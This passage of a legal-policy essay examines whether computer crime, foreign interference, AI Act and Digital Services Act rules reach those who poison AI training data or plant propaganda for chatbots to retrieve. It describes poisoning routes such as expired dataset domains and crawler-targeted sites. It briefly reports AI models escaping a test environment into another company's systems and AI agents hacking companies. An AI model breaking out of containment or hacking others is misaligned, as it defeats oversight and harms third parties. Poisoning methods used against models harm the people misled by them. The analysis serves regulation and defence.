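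Calo and colleagues worry about this kind of overreach. A court that convicts someone for altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car would struggle to explain why make-up that fools a facial recognition camera is legal. The statute also has no exception for research, so someone who planted harmless test pages to study poisoning would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges. Calo and colleagues recommend that Congress clarify the statute and exempt research into the resilience of AI systems.

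### Tampering with other people's pages

Prosecution is much simpler if the poisoner breaks into a newspaper's website and inserts a paragraph. The newspaper is then the victim, and the prosecutor can charge an ordinary hacking offence without mentioning AI. The charge would hold even if no model ever learned from the paragraph.

Wikipedia falls in between, because it invites the public to edit. A user who adds a misleading source has permission to edit, even if the edit breaks the site's rules. Some American courts used to treat a breach of a site's terms as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court rejected that approach, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted, and looked instead at whether the user had entered a part of the system that was closed to them. A prosecutor would have a better case against a user who kept returning under new names after Wikipedia blocked them.

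Expired domains also let outsiders corrupt training data. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a listed site's domain lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer has then tampered with something the dataset's makers had checked, or at least seen, and choosing a domain because it is on the list is good evidence of purpose. But the buyer owns the domain and can normally publish what it likes there, so its position on authorisation is hardly worse than Tigerweb's.

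### European and British law

EU law has a similar gap. Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish two relevant acts when done intentionally and "without right", meaning without the owner's authorisation or other legal permission. Article 5, on illegal data interference, covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible. The list doesn't include adding data, which is what a poisoner does. Article 4, on illegal system interference, does cover "inputting" data, but only if this seriously hinders or interrupts the system. Poisoning that makes a chatbot repeat propaganda doesn't meet that test if the chatbot otherwise works normally.

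A prosecutor could argue that a model's weights are data too and that the poisoner altered them, but the developer made those changes by training on material it had chosen to collect. Member states can go further than the directive, and France has done so. Its penal code punishes fraudulently introducing data into an automated system with up to five years in prison. This offence fits poisoning better, although a French court would still have to decide whether letting a crawler copy a public page is fraudulent.

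The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 probably fits the harm best. Section 3 applies when someone does an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and intends to cause, or is reckless about causing, any of several harms, including impairing "the reliability" of data. In a 2002 extradition case involving Bloomberg, English judges held that data becomes unreliable when a computer is made to record a message as coming from the wrong person. A prosecutor could apply this reasoning to an article planted under a stolen byline.

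British judges have also accepted that consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary emails but not to a flood of them intended to disrupt the system. A developer could similarly argue that it consents to its crawler collecting genuine pages but not bait. But Lennon sent his emails to the company, while the crawler collects the bait itself. The Act also generally requires either the accused or the affected computer to be in the UK, and many models are trained elsewhere.

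No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with poisoning a model, although a sealed indictment or a minor local case could have escaped notice. An indictment filed in January 2026 involves AI, but the alleged crime is conventional computer damage. The US Department of Justice (2026) accuses the defendants of deleting databases and asking an AI tool for help when they did not know the commands. A poisoning trial would need a developer willing to testify about what it trained on and how its model went wrong. Developers facing copyright claims over their training data have an obvious reason not to testify.

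### The proposal for "data defamation"

Computer crime law treats the developer as the victim, but propaganda is aimed at the people who read the model's answers. *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, a San Diego Law Review article by Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, focuses on those readers instead. It surveys existing civil claims, including fraud, nuisance and libel, and finds that each covers only part of the problem. It proposes a new civil wrong called "data defamation".

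A claimant, whether an individual or a group, would have to prove that someone intentionally put false or defamatory information into a training set, that a model trained on it then produced false or defamatory output, and that the output caused reputational or financial harm. One example given for the existing claims is an investor who manipulates training data to promote their own holdings.

This avoids the hardest parts of the computer crime charge, because nobody has to prove that a computer was damaged or that the crawler lacked permission. But the claimant would have to connect the planted text to the model's output, which is difficult when so many pages repeat the same claim. A faithful translation of a ministry's press release might also escape liability, since it is not obviously false. The three acknowledge that the US Constitution protects much false speech, including deliberate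 lies about the government. A court could more easily award damages for defaming a private person than for lying about the war.

Their definition also covers leaving out information to promote an agenda, which would describe a good deal of political writing. They list repetition, persuasive language and selective evidence among the techniques for skewing a model. Patterson explains in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, a post on a personal website, that the three used the seeding technique in the article itself to prove their point. Few people would want a court to punish them for it, so any such law would depend heavily on how judges defined falsehood and harm.

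### Foreign interference offences

Foreign interference laws focus on a person's purpose and link to a foreign state, and they don't require damage to a computer. Under section 13 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023*, a person commits an offence by engaging in "prohibited conduct" for a foreign power while intending to cause an "interference effect" or being reckless about causing one. Such effects include interfering with how people take part in British politics and prejudicing the safety or interests of the UK. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Intending to benefit a foreign power can also establish the link to it, so prosecutors might not need evidence that the foreign power ordered the conduct.

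Prohibited conduct includes coercion and anything that is already a crime, but the most useful category here is misrepresentation. It includes giving a false impression of who someone is or what they are doing, and presenting true information misleadingly. A network that published accurate press releases as independent local news could therefore qualify. The prosecution wouldn't have to find a reader who was fooled, only show that a reasonable person would consider the presentation misleading. But if a site openly credited every article to RIA Novosti, there might be no misrepresentation to charge.

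The offence would be easiest to apply to someone in Britain who ran such sites for a foreign state. The Act can also cover conduct abroad, but British police can't arrest anyone in Crimea. Police have used section 13, though apparently not for anything like grooming. The solicitor Veale describes three people charged under both section 13 and section 3, which concerns assisting a foreign intelligence service.

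The offence may have more effect through the UK's Online Safety Act, which lists it as a priority offence. Search services must use proportionate systems to minimise the risk that users encounter content connected to priority offences, even if nobody has been convicted. Ofcom, the regulator, considers chatbots that search multiple websites to be search services, so their providers might have to keep such content out of retrieval results.

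But the provider needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including intent and the link to a foreign power. It would probably rely on governments and researchers to identify the network, so the duty would be of little use against an operation nobody had exposed. An answer generated from the model's weights is even harder to fit into this scheme because it contains no link to a page that the provider could remove.

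### The seizure of Doppelgänger's domains

The most substantial criminal action against a network of propaganda sites did not rely on any of these offences. On 4 September 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains used by Doppelgänger. An FBI agent set out the evidence in the affidavit that drew on Gambashidze's notes. To get the warrant, the government had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

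The main legal ground was money laundering. The US had already sanctioned the Social Design Agency, its partner company Structura and the Kremlin official Sergei Kiriyenko. People working for them paid American companies for domains without the required licence. Sending money into the US to promote a sanctions violation counts as money laundering, and the government did not have to show that the money itself came from a crime.

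The second ground, trademark counterfeiting, applied to only some of the domains. Washingtonpost.pm, for example, copied the Washington Post's logo and design and put a real journalist's name and photograph on invented articles. The government accused the operators of spreading propaganda, but neither ground required proof that an article was false or that anyone had believed it.

A month later, the government used computer crime law in a different case to seize 41 domains from the Callisto Group, hackers linked to Russian intelligence. Boyle, Pustilnik and Drell (2025), in *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain*, note that those domains served a phishing campaign intended to gain unauthorised access to victims' computers and email. Doppelgänger's sites, by contrast, published material for people to read.

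The seizures had little lasting effect. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, most of them online within 24 hours. The operators kept the old names but changed the endings, for example to .cc or .so, moved old articles across, and published as much as before. The new sites were easy to recognise because they had the same Google Analytics accounts as the old ones, and all but one used Namecheap, an American company. A second round of seizures should therefore have been possible.

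### Whether it would work against sites built for crawlers

Unlike the Pravda network's sites, Doppelgänger's cloned newspapers generally didn't appear in search engines, and their home pages were blank or showed an error. Readers reached individual articles through links that fake accounts posted on social media. The operators could replace a seized domain by posting new links.

Seizing domains might do more harm to a grooming operation, whose sites are built for crawlers, than it did to Doppelgänger, at least for retrieval. If the government seized a Pravda domain, the links that help its search ranking would lead to a seizure notice. The operators could republish every article elsewhere within a day, but they would have to attract new links.

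The legal grounds are less certain. The trademark argument would probably fail, since the Pravda sites don't pose as the Washington Post or any other American newspaper. The money laundering argument depends on a violation of American law, so the EU's listing of Tigerweb is irrelevant. But a December 2014 American executive order prohibited supplying services to occupied Crimea, where Tigerweb is based. As long as that order stands, selling the company a domain could be a violation even if the United States has never sanctioned it by name.

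The government would also need a payment into or out of the US and a domain company that would obey the warrant. The second is easier. In 2025 many of the Pravda sites were subdomains of a single .com address, and the Virginia company VeriSign runs the central register for .com, so one order could have taken all of those sites offline. The payment might be harder to trace if Tigerweb had bought the domain through a Russian seller. Boyle and colleagues call the money laundering theory novel and doubt that the government would want to defend it in a public dispute without also having a more conventional ground. Russian propagandists are unlikely to hire American lawyers to contest a seizure, but a commercial poisoner might.

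Another case like Doppelgänger would also depend on political will. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had coordinated work on such operations. The Philadelphia field office that investigated Doppelgänger could still prepare another affidavit, but someone in Washington would have to consider the case worth pursuing.

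## The case for regulating developers: the EU AI Act

The European Union can give orders to OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which have offices and paying customers in Europe, but it cannot make Tigerweb take down its sites. Supporters of regulating developers start from this difference. They add that developers should pay for checking their training data, because they choose which pages to copy and keep, and earn money from the resulting models.

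*Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, suggests that some companies' preference for unpaid material gives propagandists an opportunity. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 67% of the sites it considers top quality don't let AI companies use their work for free. Propaganda sites do, so they make up a larger share of the free material. Developers could pay for better news, and those that save money by not doing so have some responsibility for the result.

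Food law works similarly. A bakery that receives contaminated flour is a victim of whoever contaminated it, but it still has to check its ingredients, because its customers can't.

A regulator also needs less evidence than a prosecutor. It can ask whether a developer checks its data without having to find out who planted a particular page or why. It can also order the developer to change the model, whereas seizing a domain does not affect a model already trained on its pages.

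The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main example of this approach. It requires some companies to guard against data poisoning, but that duty doesn't cover the general chatbots that propagandists are trying to influence.

### What the Act requires

The Act treats AI systems differently according to their use. High-risk systems are those whose failure could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as examples exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery.

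Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The responsible company is the "provider", normally the model's developer.

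| Article | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Check the origin and quality of training data | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |
| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Protect the system against errors and attacks, including data poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |
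| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model, summarise its training data, adopt a copyright policy | August 2025 | The AI Office, since August 2026 |
| 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025 | The AI Office, since August 2026 |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

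Article 10 requires providers to manage where their data comes from, how they clean and label it, and what is missing from it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's purpose. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone introduced an error deliberately, but planted text that is accurate but one-sided may contain no errors. Providers must also look for bias, but only where it could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

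Article 15 is the only article that names data poisoning. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data. To do all of this, a provider would need to test the finished system for signs of poisoning and have a plan for repairing or retraining it, in addition to filtering the data before training.

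Computer crime law is hard to apply to poisoners who publish on their own websites, because it is unclear whether they are doing anything "unauthorised". The same word in Article 15 of the AI Act raises the same question. It should matter less there, since Article 15 expressly mentions data poisoning and does not carry prison sentences. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model produce errors, so it could apply to a web page planted for an AI system to retrieve.

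Article 15 deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, but engineers don't always separate the two. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have hostile or innocent causes, and that either kind can come from the training data. A provider that can't tell whether somebody planted a false page would be wise to meet the requirements of both paragraphs.

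Article 53 mostly requires documentation. A developer must give the AI Office technical documents on request, including an account of where its data came from, how it filtered the data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. Developers of openly released models don't have to do this unless their models carry systemic risk. All developers must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

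The summary could help researchers who track propaganda, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it mainly as a way for copyright holders and others to exercise their rights. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list roughly the top tenth of the domains they took data from, ranked by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies. A Pravda domain with tens of thousands of articles could well appear on that list. But the template has a separate entry for public datasets, and a developer that got the same articles from Common Crawl may only need to name the archive.

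Compliance was poor at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The AI Office could not yet impose fines then. Blankvoort and colleagues also note that the template asks developers about removing illegal content, a category that would leave out most propaganda.

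Article 55 is more demanding. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks as the AI Act defines them, including their sources, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention training data.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

Articles 10 and 15 were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, came into force and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports Parliament's explanation that the necessary technical standards and support measures were not ready.

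The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 15, 53 or 55. The duty to prevent data poisoning is therefore worded as it was in 2024, but no provider has to comply with it yet.

### A poisoned hospital triage system

Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The vendor trained it partly on medical text from the open web, where a seller of headache remedies had planted hundreds of fake case reports claiming that a sudden, violent headache is rarely serious. The software puts a patient with such a headache at the back of the queue, even though it can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.

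Articles 10 and 15 fit this case well. An inspector could ask where the vendor got the reports, whether a doctor had checked a sample, and how the software ranked well-known emergencies before the hospital bought it. The vendor and the inspector could use standard medical references to decide what counts as an error.

The starting date is less clear. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone high-risk uses, which would mean a start date of December 2027. But such software is often a medical device too, and the National Law Review puts medical devices in the group with the August 2028 deadline. The Omnibus doesn't specify which date applies to a system in both groups, so a careful vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

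A vendor that sells the software before the relevant date has no duties under either article until it significantly changes the design. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities, which may include a public hospital, must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit Articles 10 and 15 for certain regulated products, including medical devices, because existing product law gives equal protection. A triage system could therefore be in use for years before anyone could enforce the poisoning duty against its maker.

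A French authority, probably the one that already supervises medical devices, would enforce the rules. The AI Office normally takes over when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, but the Omnibus excludes regulated products such as medical devices from this. National governments have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

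The case becomes harder if the vendor adapted another company's general-purpose model, because the fake reports might then be in pre-training data that the vendor has never seen. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and access the vendor needs to comply. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the British law firm Penningtons, describes the data supply chain as the weakest point in most AI systems and advises buyers to ask for audit rights, records of where data came from and warranties about its integrity. The advice is sensible, but a small medical software company has little leverage to demand such terms from OpenAI or Google.

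### A chatbot that repeats planted war claims

Suppose a general chatbot tells a user in Antwerp the Radio Prima story about Zelenskyy's phone call to De Wever. The model learned the story in training from the Pravda sites, and the chatbot presents it as fact.

Articles 10 and 15 don't apply, because a general chatbot is not a high-risk system. Bentzen explains that the Act usually treats chatbots as "limited risk", although a system intended to influence elections would be high-risk. The main duty for limited-risk systems is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. This duty has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but it probably wouldn't have helped the user in Antwerp, who presumably already knew they were using a chatbot.

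The Act also prohibits some AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban would be hard to apply to a developer whose model had learned a lie without anyone noticing.

Article 53 does apply. The AI Office could ask the developer how it chose and filtered its news sources, and the public summary might list the site. But the article doesn't require the developer to have a propaganda filter. A company that filtered nothing and documented this honestly would have a good argument that it had complied.

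Article 55 applies if the model is among the most capable. Repeating planted claims is arguably a systemic risk under the AI Act, since a popular chatbot can mislead millions of people and the definition includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, cheap model can repeat the same story. The invented phone call is surely too minor to qualify by itself. A coordinated effort to change what several leading models told voters before an election would be much more likely to qualify.

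The other parts of Article 55 help less. The Act defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. One false answer about a phone call would not normally qualify. The security duty mainly covers break-ins, leaks and stolen models, and grooming involves none of these.

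The AI Office would enforce both articles, and it also supervises the chatbot if the same company made the chatbot and the model. The duties in these articles have applied since August 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. If the chatbot had found the story through a live search instead, the rules on training data would be irrelevant, and the Digital Services Act would matter more.

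### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as an optional way to make a model safer. The security measures are mostly intended to stop outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing a model's weights. They also include checking training data for signs of tampering, as a precaution against insiders. This check might catch text planted on the open web too, though the drafters don't seem to have had that in mind.

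Signatories must always assess four of what the AI Act calls systemic risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The obvious example is a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write persuasive messages. In grooming, the propagandist never uses the chatbot, and the chatbot's owner doesn't know it is spreading propaganda. A developer could reasonably count grooming as harmful manipulation, since it still misleads large numbers of people on purpose, but could also leave it out of its assessment without clearly breaking the code.

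If a developer did include the deliberate corruption of public data among its systemic risks, someone at the company would be responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides independent assurance.

The code's copyright chapter is stricter about sources. Signatories promise that their crawlers will avoid websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. They make no similar promise about outlets under the EU's broadcasting ban, such as RT, even though the EU publishes the names of those outlets. Adding them to the promise would be easy, although it would not cover sites that republish their articles.

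The signatories to the code that the European Commission announced in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, states that most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it.

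### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office. Mätzler also reports that developers with the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.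 Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Office asked about planted propaganda.

The Office was responding to more dramatic events. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to sort out their own problems and warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

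A recall would be the most direct remedy for a badly poisoned model, because it would remove the corrupted weights from the market. But it would be disproportionate for a model that repeats a few false claims about Ukraine. It would also do little about an openly released model, since the developer can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers this. If the Act may not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers, it would be even harder to apply it to a model that repeats a planted news story.

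For now, the Office's most useful power against grooming is probably its ability to ask questions. It could ask all major developers whether they exclude the Pravda network's known addresses and how they test for the network's claims. Researchers outside the companies can't get reliable answers to either question.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that the Act places no duty on the poisoner. Its obligations apply to companies that make, sell or use AI systems, and as far as anyone knows, Tigerweb does none of this in the EU. The Act also would not penalize the person who planted the fake headache reports, but the triage vendor could face a large fine. Supporters reply that the Act is a safety law and leaves punishment to other laws. This is a good answer in the medical case, where the vendor chose to rely on unchecked reports, but it is less convincing for a developer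 that took reasonable precautions against a hostile state and failed. A fair regulator would judge that developer by its precautions, and phrases such as "where appropriate" allow this.

The same phrases make the duties hard to apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin complains that the Act does little to explain attacks such as data poisoning or what measures would be appropriate, and suggests that companies may have to look to the United States for guidance. Technical standards should eventually make this clearer. A standard could require a company to keep records of its sources, sample them for planted text and test the finished model, without setting a percentage of poisoned data that it must catch.

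A regulator can consult medical evidence in the triage case, but has no technical standard for deciding what counts as an error in reporting on a war. If a similar duty covered news in general chatbots, a public authority might have to decide which account of a disputed attack was correct, or a developer might delete anything that looked controversial. This is a serious reason not to extend Article 10 in its current form to chatbots. A narrower duty to exclude outlets that the EU has already banned, and networks that it has publicly identified, would require officials to judge far less about what is true.

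Small and open developers object to the cost. A large company can afford lawyers and a team to investigate data sources, whereas a university group that releases a model for free may have neither. The Act already has an exemption for open models, and the Omnibus offers smaller companies simpler documentation for high-risk systems. The first five summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found came from outside the group of major developers, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle to publishing them.

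A duty to filter would be a heavier burden than publishing a summary. A developer without Tilde's knowledge of Russian might respond by leaving out languages whose sources it couldn't judge. Speakers of those languages would get a worse model. Governments could reduce this burden by publishing a shared list of known propaganda domains, although developers would still have to find the copies and translations themselves.

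### China and the United States

China regulates training data much more directly than the EU. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use lawful sources and take steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A 2024 technical standard requires them to check a sample of each source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

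A threshold like this would address the complaint that European standards are vague, but it works only because the state defines what is harmful. Bentzen notes that Chinese generative AI is not allowed to produce content that violates the government's "core socialist values", and that DeepSeek repeats official positions on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. A Chinese filter that removes planted falsehoods will also remove accurate accounts of the 1989 massacre.

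Chinese officials have also treated poisoning as a security threat. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that poisoned training data could disrupt financial markets, cause public panic and lead to wrong medical advice. It called for control of data at the source, risk assessments and regular data cleaning. The ministry has an interest in tighter control of information, but many Western security agencies would list similar dangers.

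The United States has no comparable federal statute requiring developers of general-purpose models to check their training data for planted material or to publish a summary of that data. American security agencies issued advice on protecting AI data, including from poisoned web data, in May 2025, but companies do not have to follow it. Mills reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

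In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies not to buy AI services that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order is aimed at developers' political leanings, not at outsiders who corrupt their data. In December 2025 he ordered a federal effort to stop states from regulating AI, which could affect California's law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. American developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe must still publish the summary that the EU requires, and Americans can read it too.

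## The case for platform and search law: the Digital Services Act

A planted page starts to mislead people when a search engine ranks it, a social network recommends it or a chatbot repeats it, so supporters of platform law would place the legal duty on the companies that run these services. Those companies can change what their users see within hours, wherever the poisoner lives. Like the AI Act, such rules apply regardless of who planted the page, whether a Russian network, a Chinese public relations firm or a seller of headache remedies.

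This approach also covers live search, which the AI Act's rules on training data leave out. The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which regulates "intermediary services", businesses that carry, store or help people find other people's material. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have extra duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine (VLOSE).

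### The poisoner's website and the companies that carry it

The DSA hardly applies to the poisoner. A company that publishes articles on its own website is not an intermediary, so Tigerweb has no duties under the DSA for what it posts on the Pravda sites. It would have some duties if it let readers post comments, because it would then be storing other people's words.

A web host is an intermediary, and under Article 6 it isn't liable for a customer's illegal material unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it quickly. Article 16 requires hosts to give everyone a way to report illegal content. This also applies to social networks and public messaging channels, so Telegram must deal with reports about the channels that spread the invented phone call between Zelenskyy and De Wever. These rules don't apply to a server in Russia whose owner offers no service in the EU.

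These rules apply only to illegal material, which the DSA defines as material contrary to EU law or the law of a member state. An invented phone call between two politicians is generally lawful. But the broadcasting ban forbids operators to distribute RT articles, so a copy on a Pravda site is arguably illegal content, and anyone could report it to a European host. The host would then have to work out which of the site's thousands of translated articles came from RT.

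### Lawful falsehood as a risk to manage

European lawmakers made the largest online services responsible for what their own systems do with false statements, rather than having companies or officials remove every one. Article 34, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Digital Services Act* (2022), requires these services to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems". These are society-wide risks, including harm to civic discourse, elections and public security, and most war propaganda falls into these categories. Under Recital 84, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, providers should consider misleading content even when it is lawful.

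Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks they find. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the measures must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the specific risk. Without deleting anything, a search engine could rank a site lower, label it or explain who runs it.

PPC Land's *Systemic risk* notes that providers' assessments must also examine intentional manipulation, including by bot networks and fake accounts, and consider differences between regions and languages. Pages written to get into a chatbot's search results fit this description well, even if the poisoner never opens an account with the chatbot. Language matters because a topic can have plenty of reliable coverage in English and almost none in Latvian.

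An official enforcing these rules doesn't have to decide whether a particular article is true, which answers one of the main objections to extending the AI Act's data rules to news. But the duty is vague, so a provider could write a long assessment, demote a few sites and argue that it had done enough. Someone misled by a chatbot also can't use Article 34 to demand a correction.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

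Search engines must publish their European user numbers every six months. In October 2025 OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature. The figure was about 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI told Euractiv these numbers include only search, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT only for other things. Both figures are far above the threshold, and the argument was about whether a chatbot is a search engine.

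According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" containing information related to the request. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer queries "by searching the web".

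The case for the Commission's view rests mainly on those three words about format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation six months beforehand, points out that the definition doesn't require a list of links. It also argues that because the DSA addresses the risks a service creates, what the service does should matter more than how it was built. This is persuasive for questions people might once have typed into Google, since it would be odd if the company's duties disappeared because the answer was a paragraph.

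Critics question whether ChatGPT is an "intermediary" under the DSA. Legal scholar Joan Barata, interviewed for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), said that it doesn't seem to belong to any of the Act's three kinds of intermediary, which carry data, store it temporarily or host it. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues that a search engine mostly directs people to what others have written and stays fairly neutral about it, while a chatbot writes most of its output itself.

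Verfassungsblog replies that ChatGPT hosts information because it stores users' feedback. This argument is weak, since remembering a user's preferences has little to do with publishing search results. A better argument is that when ChatGPT searches, it selects other people's pages and links to them, much as Google does, and then adds a summary. That answers Barata and Bassini when ChatGPT has searched, but not when it has answered from its weights alone.

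The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform, like a social network, instead of a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that this would have helped OpenAI, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that someone else wrote its sentences. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said ChatGPT was considered a search engine because it can direct a user to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

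OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

The extra duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies a company. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline.

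OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by then. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be more demanding for AI companies than for older online services, because AI companies change their models and features so often. A new version of ChatGPT that chose its sources differently could require a new assessment.

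An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year, although OpenAI chooses the auditor. The company must also have an internal compliance team separate from its other operations. The Commission supervises these obligations together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, and can impose fines of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

Article 40 may be the most useful part of the Act for studying grooming. It lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. A team could ask how often ChatGPT retrieved Pravda pages for European users, in which languages and for what kinds of question. Outside tests can't show this, because the testers choose the questions. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is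 already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that researchers might even be able to demand training data or model weights if they need them to identify a systemic risk. OpenAI would surely resist, and the DSA protects trade secrets and confidential information. A request for a list of domains in the training data would be easier to defend than one for the weights.

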